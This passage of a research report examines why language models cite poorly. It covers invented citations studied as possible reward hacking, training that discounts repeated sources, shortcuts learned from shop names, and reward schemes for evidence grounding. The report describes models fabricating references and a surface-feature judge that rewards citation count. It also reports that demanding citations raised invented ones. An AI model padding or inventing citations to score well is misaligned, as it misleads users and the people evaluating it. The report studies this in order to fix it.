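The closest evidence comes from models answering without search. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions to 12 versions of open-weight models, taken from four stages of training. The table shows the average number of citations per answer.

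| Stage of training | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained to predict text | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| After training on example answers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| After training on preferences | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Final release | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

Training on preferences increased the number of citations by 53% to 75%, consistent with the worry about votes. But it doesn't explain most of the increase in invented citations, which came earlier, when the models were trained on example answers. Compared with the base models, the odds that an answer contained an invented citation were about 10 times as high after training on example answers and 17 times as high after training on preferences.

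Naboulsi also built a simple judge that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It rated OLMo's final release above the base model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the result was nearly always a tie. A reward like this would encourage more citations and would be unable to detect references that don't exist.

The paper concludes that this is possible but not proven. The models may cite more only because training made them better at following instructions, and the study did not test the effect of changing the reward. A direct test would train two copies of the same search model on the same votes, with the advantage from extra citations removed for one copy, and compare how suitable their cited sources are.

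More searching alone doesn't solve the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and Huber, 2026) compared citations with the pages they linked to. For two leading models, the accuracy of the cited claims fell by about 42% on average as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

### Training a model to discount copies

A more targeted kind of training can correct a particular fault. Schuster and colleagues, who found that repeating a table could reverse a model's ranking of sources, trained Gemma 3 4B to resist this. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as a "teacher" and adjusted another, the "student":

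1. The teacher reads two conflicting tables from different sources and gives a probability for each answer.
2. The student reads the same two tables, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.
3. The student then reads a version in which one table appears twice. Training moves its probabilities towards the ones the teacher gave when nothing was repeated.

The quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum:

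loss = 0.2 × (student's distance from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (student's distance from the teacher with repetition)

"Distance" here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The teacher supplies the target, so no one has to label the right answer.

The training examples used newspapers and named people as sources. The researchers then tested the student on government agencies and social media users, two kinds of source it had not seen in training. The figures are in percentage points.

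| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a government table over one with no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repeating the table with no source | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for a government table over a social media user's | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repeating the social media user's table | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The paper's headline figures, a 79.2% cut in the effect of repetition with 72.5% of the original preference kept, both come from the first comparison. In the second, the method nearly tripled the preference for government sources instead of just preserving it. More importantly, repetition no longer reversed the ranking in either comparison.

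It is unclear how much of this is due to the training, because the "after" figures also include a prompt telling the model to consider credibility. The researchers also trained only one small model. The copies were exact, so ordinary software could have removed them, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. Ten rewordings of the magnesium preprint would be a harder test. The training also passes the teacher model's preferences on to the student, including any bad ones.

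### When a source becomes a shortcut

Training can also create a preference for a source by accident. Song and colleagues showed this with shopping, using direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as better. In each of 5,000 pairs, the better response chose the product that met more of the shopper's requirements. The researchers controlled how often that product carried a particular shop's name.

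They then tested three small models on pairs of products that met the requirements equally well. A model with no preference would choose each shop half the time.

| How often the shop had the better product in training | Choices of an invented shop | Choices of Amazon over a rival |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% of pairs | About 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
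| 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The models learned to use a shop's name to choose between products because the name usually appeared with the better one, even though training did not reward them for choosing a shop. They kept using the name when the products were equally good. Balanced training almost completely removed their existing preference for Amazon.

If the better paper in the training examples nearly always came from a famous journal, a model could similarly learn to favor papers from famous journals without assessing the papers themselves. This is a guess, because the experiment covered only products.

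Balancing may also be the wrong remedy for papers, because it teaches a model that the source's name carries no information, when acceptance by a journal is some evidence of quality. It would be better to keep the names roughly as informative as they are and add many examples where the content should outweigh them, such as a sound preprint paired with a retracted journal article.

### Rewarding good use of evidence

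Many developers train research agents, models that search repeatedly before answering, by rewarding correct final answers. This training doesn't seem to teach careful citation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) detected no improvement in how honestly such agents cited their sources. However, the test gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search, so it may have missed some of what they had learned.

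Newer rewards also depend on the evidence, but usually not on its credibility. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives correct answers an extra reward for comprehensive reasoning, claims grounded in sources, and evidence that connects from one step to the next. An answer that relied on a supplement shop's page could meet all three criteria. *SOAR* (2026) calls its method "source-aware", but the reward depends on whether the agent correctly declares where its evidence came from, so an agent that openly relied on the engineer's blog would score well.

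One of the few rewards with an explicit term for credibility appears in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026), which trains a small model to decide which search agents should handle a request:

reward = a × (fit between agents and request) + b × [c × relevance + (1 − c) × trust]

The weights a and b add up to 1, and a is larger. If b were 0.4 and c were 0.7, trust would make up 12% of the reward. A language model scores trust, so if it overrates famous websites, training will pass that error on to the model being trained.

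The most developed attempt is by Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (a different team from the one that counted invented references). Their reward model asks up to six questions in order:

1. Does the main claim cite a real, relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Are those sources independent?
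4. If the retrieved documents disagree, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer avoid overstating agreement or, if there is a conflict, explain which source takes which side?
6. If there is a conflict, does the answer sensibly weigh the sources' authority, how recent they are and whether they are consistent?

The score is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes every question that applies. The reward is (score − 1) ÷ 6.

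The researchers first audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed a correctness check, but 33% relied on sources that weren't independent, and another 12.5% overlooked a conflict. These answers would still have received the maximum reward if it were based on correctness alone.

Qwen3-8B was then trained with the reward, while the retrieved documents were kept fixed. On 512 questions, a separate judge's average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers scoring at least 5 rose from 19% to 40%.

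Most of that gain came from the first two questions. Before training, 228 answers failed one of them, and afterwards only 24 did. Among answers that reached the question on independence, the average score rose only from 4.16 to 4.34. The trained model clearly learned to cite several relevant documents, but there is much less evidence that it learned to judge them. It also couldn't look for better ones, because the documents were fixed.

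The scale also works poorly for new research. If the magnesium preprint were the only study of its kind, an honest answer citing it alone would fail the second question and earn a reward of 0.17. If the answer also cited a press release about the preprint, it would fail at the third question instead and earn 0.33, although the press release adds no evidence. The researchers recognise that no truthful answer can score above 3 when all the support comes from one origin. A fairer reward would give full marks for stating plainly that a claim rests on one unreviewed study.

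### Instructions and written rules

Instructing a model is cheaper than training it, but instructions can backfire. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74% in models trained beyond the base stage. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to 45%. Search reduces the need to invent references, but requiring two sources could still lead a tool to cite something irrelevant when it has found only one relevant source.

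Adding to the prompt that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. Some of the lost citations were probably genuine, so a designer would need to check how many genuine citations the instruction removes as well as how many wrong ones it prevents.

Giving the model the facts it would otherwise infer from a source's name may be more useful. In the shopping experiments by Song and colleagues, models relied less on a shop's name once both products showed a price. A search tool could similarly attach the review status and sample size to each paper. Nobody seems to have tested whether that reduces models' reliance on a journal's name.

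Developers also write general rules for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". This describes the document's role and doesn't measure how well Claude chooses sources.

Anthropic's advice to users is more cautious. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, the company says that the quality of an answer "depends on the underlying sources" and advises users to review the ones Claude cites. This is good advice, but the trust experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that few people will follow it.

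Seo and colleagues judged 31.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations unsuitable, in answers collected about two months after Anthropic published the constitution. This result can't show whether the constitution had an effect, because there was no version of the model trained without it for comparison.

A developer could measure the effect of a single rule by giving a model the same four documents on magnesium, including a preprint and a journal article, many times, with and without the instruction "say when a study has not been peer-reviewed". The developer could then compare how often the answers label the preprint correctly, mislabel the journal article, or leave the preprint out.
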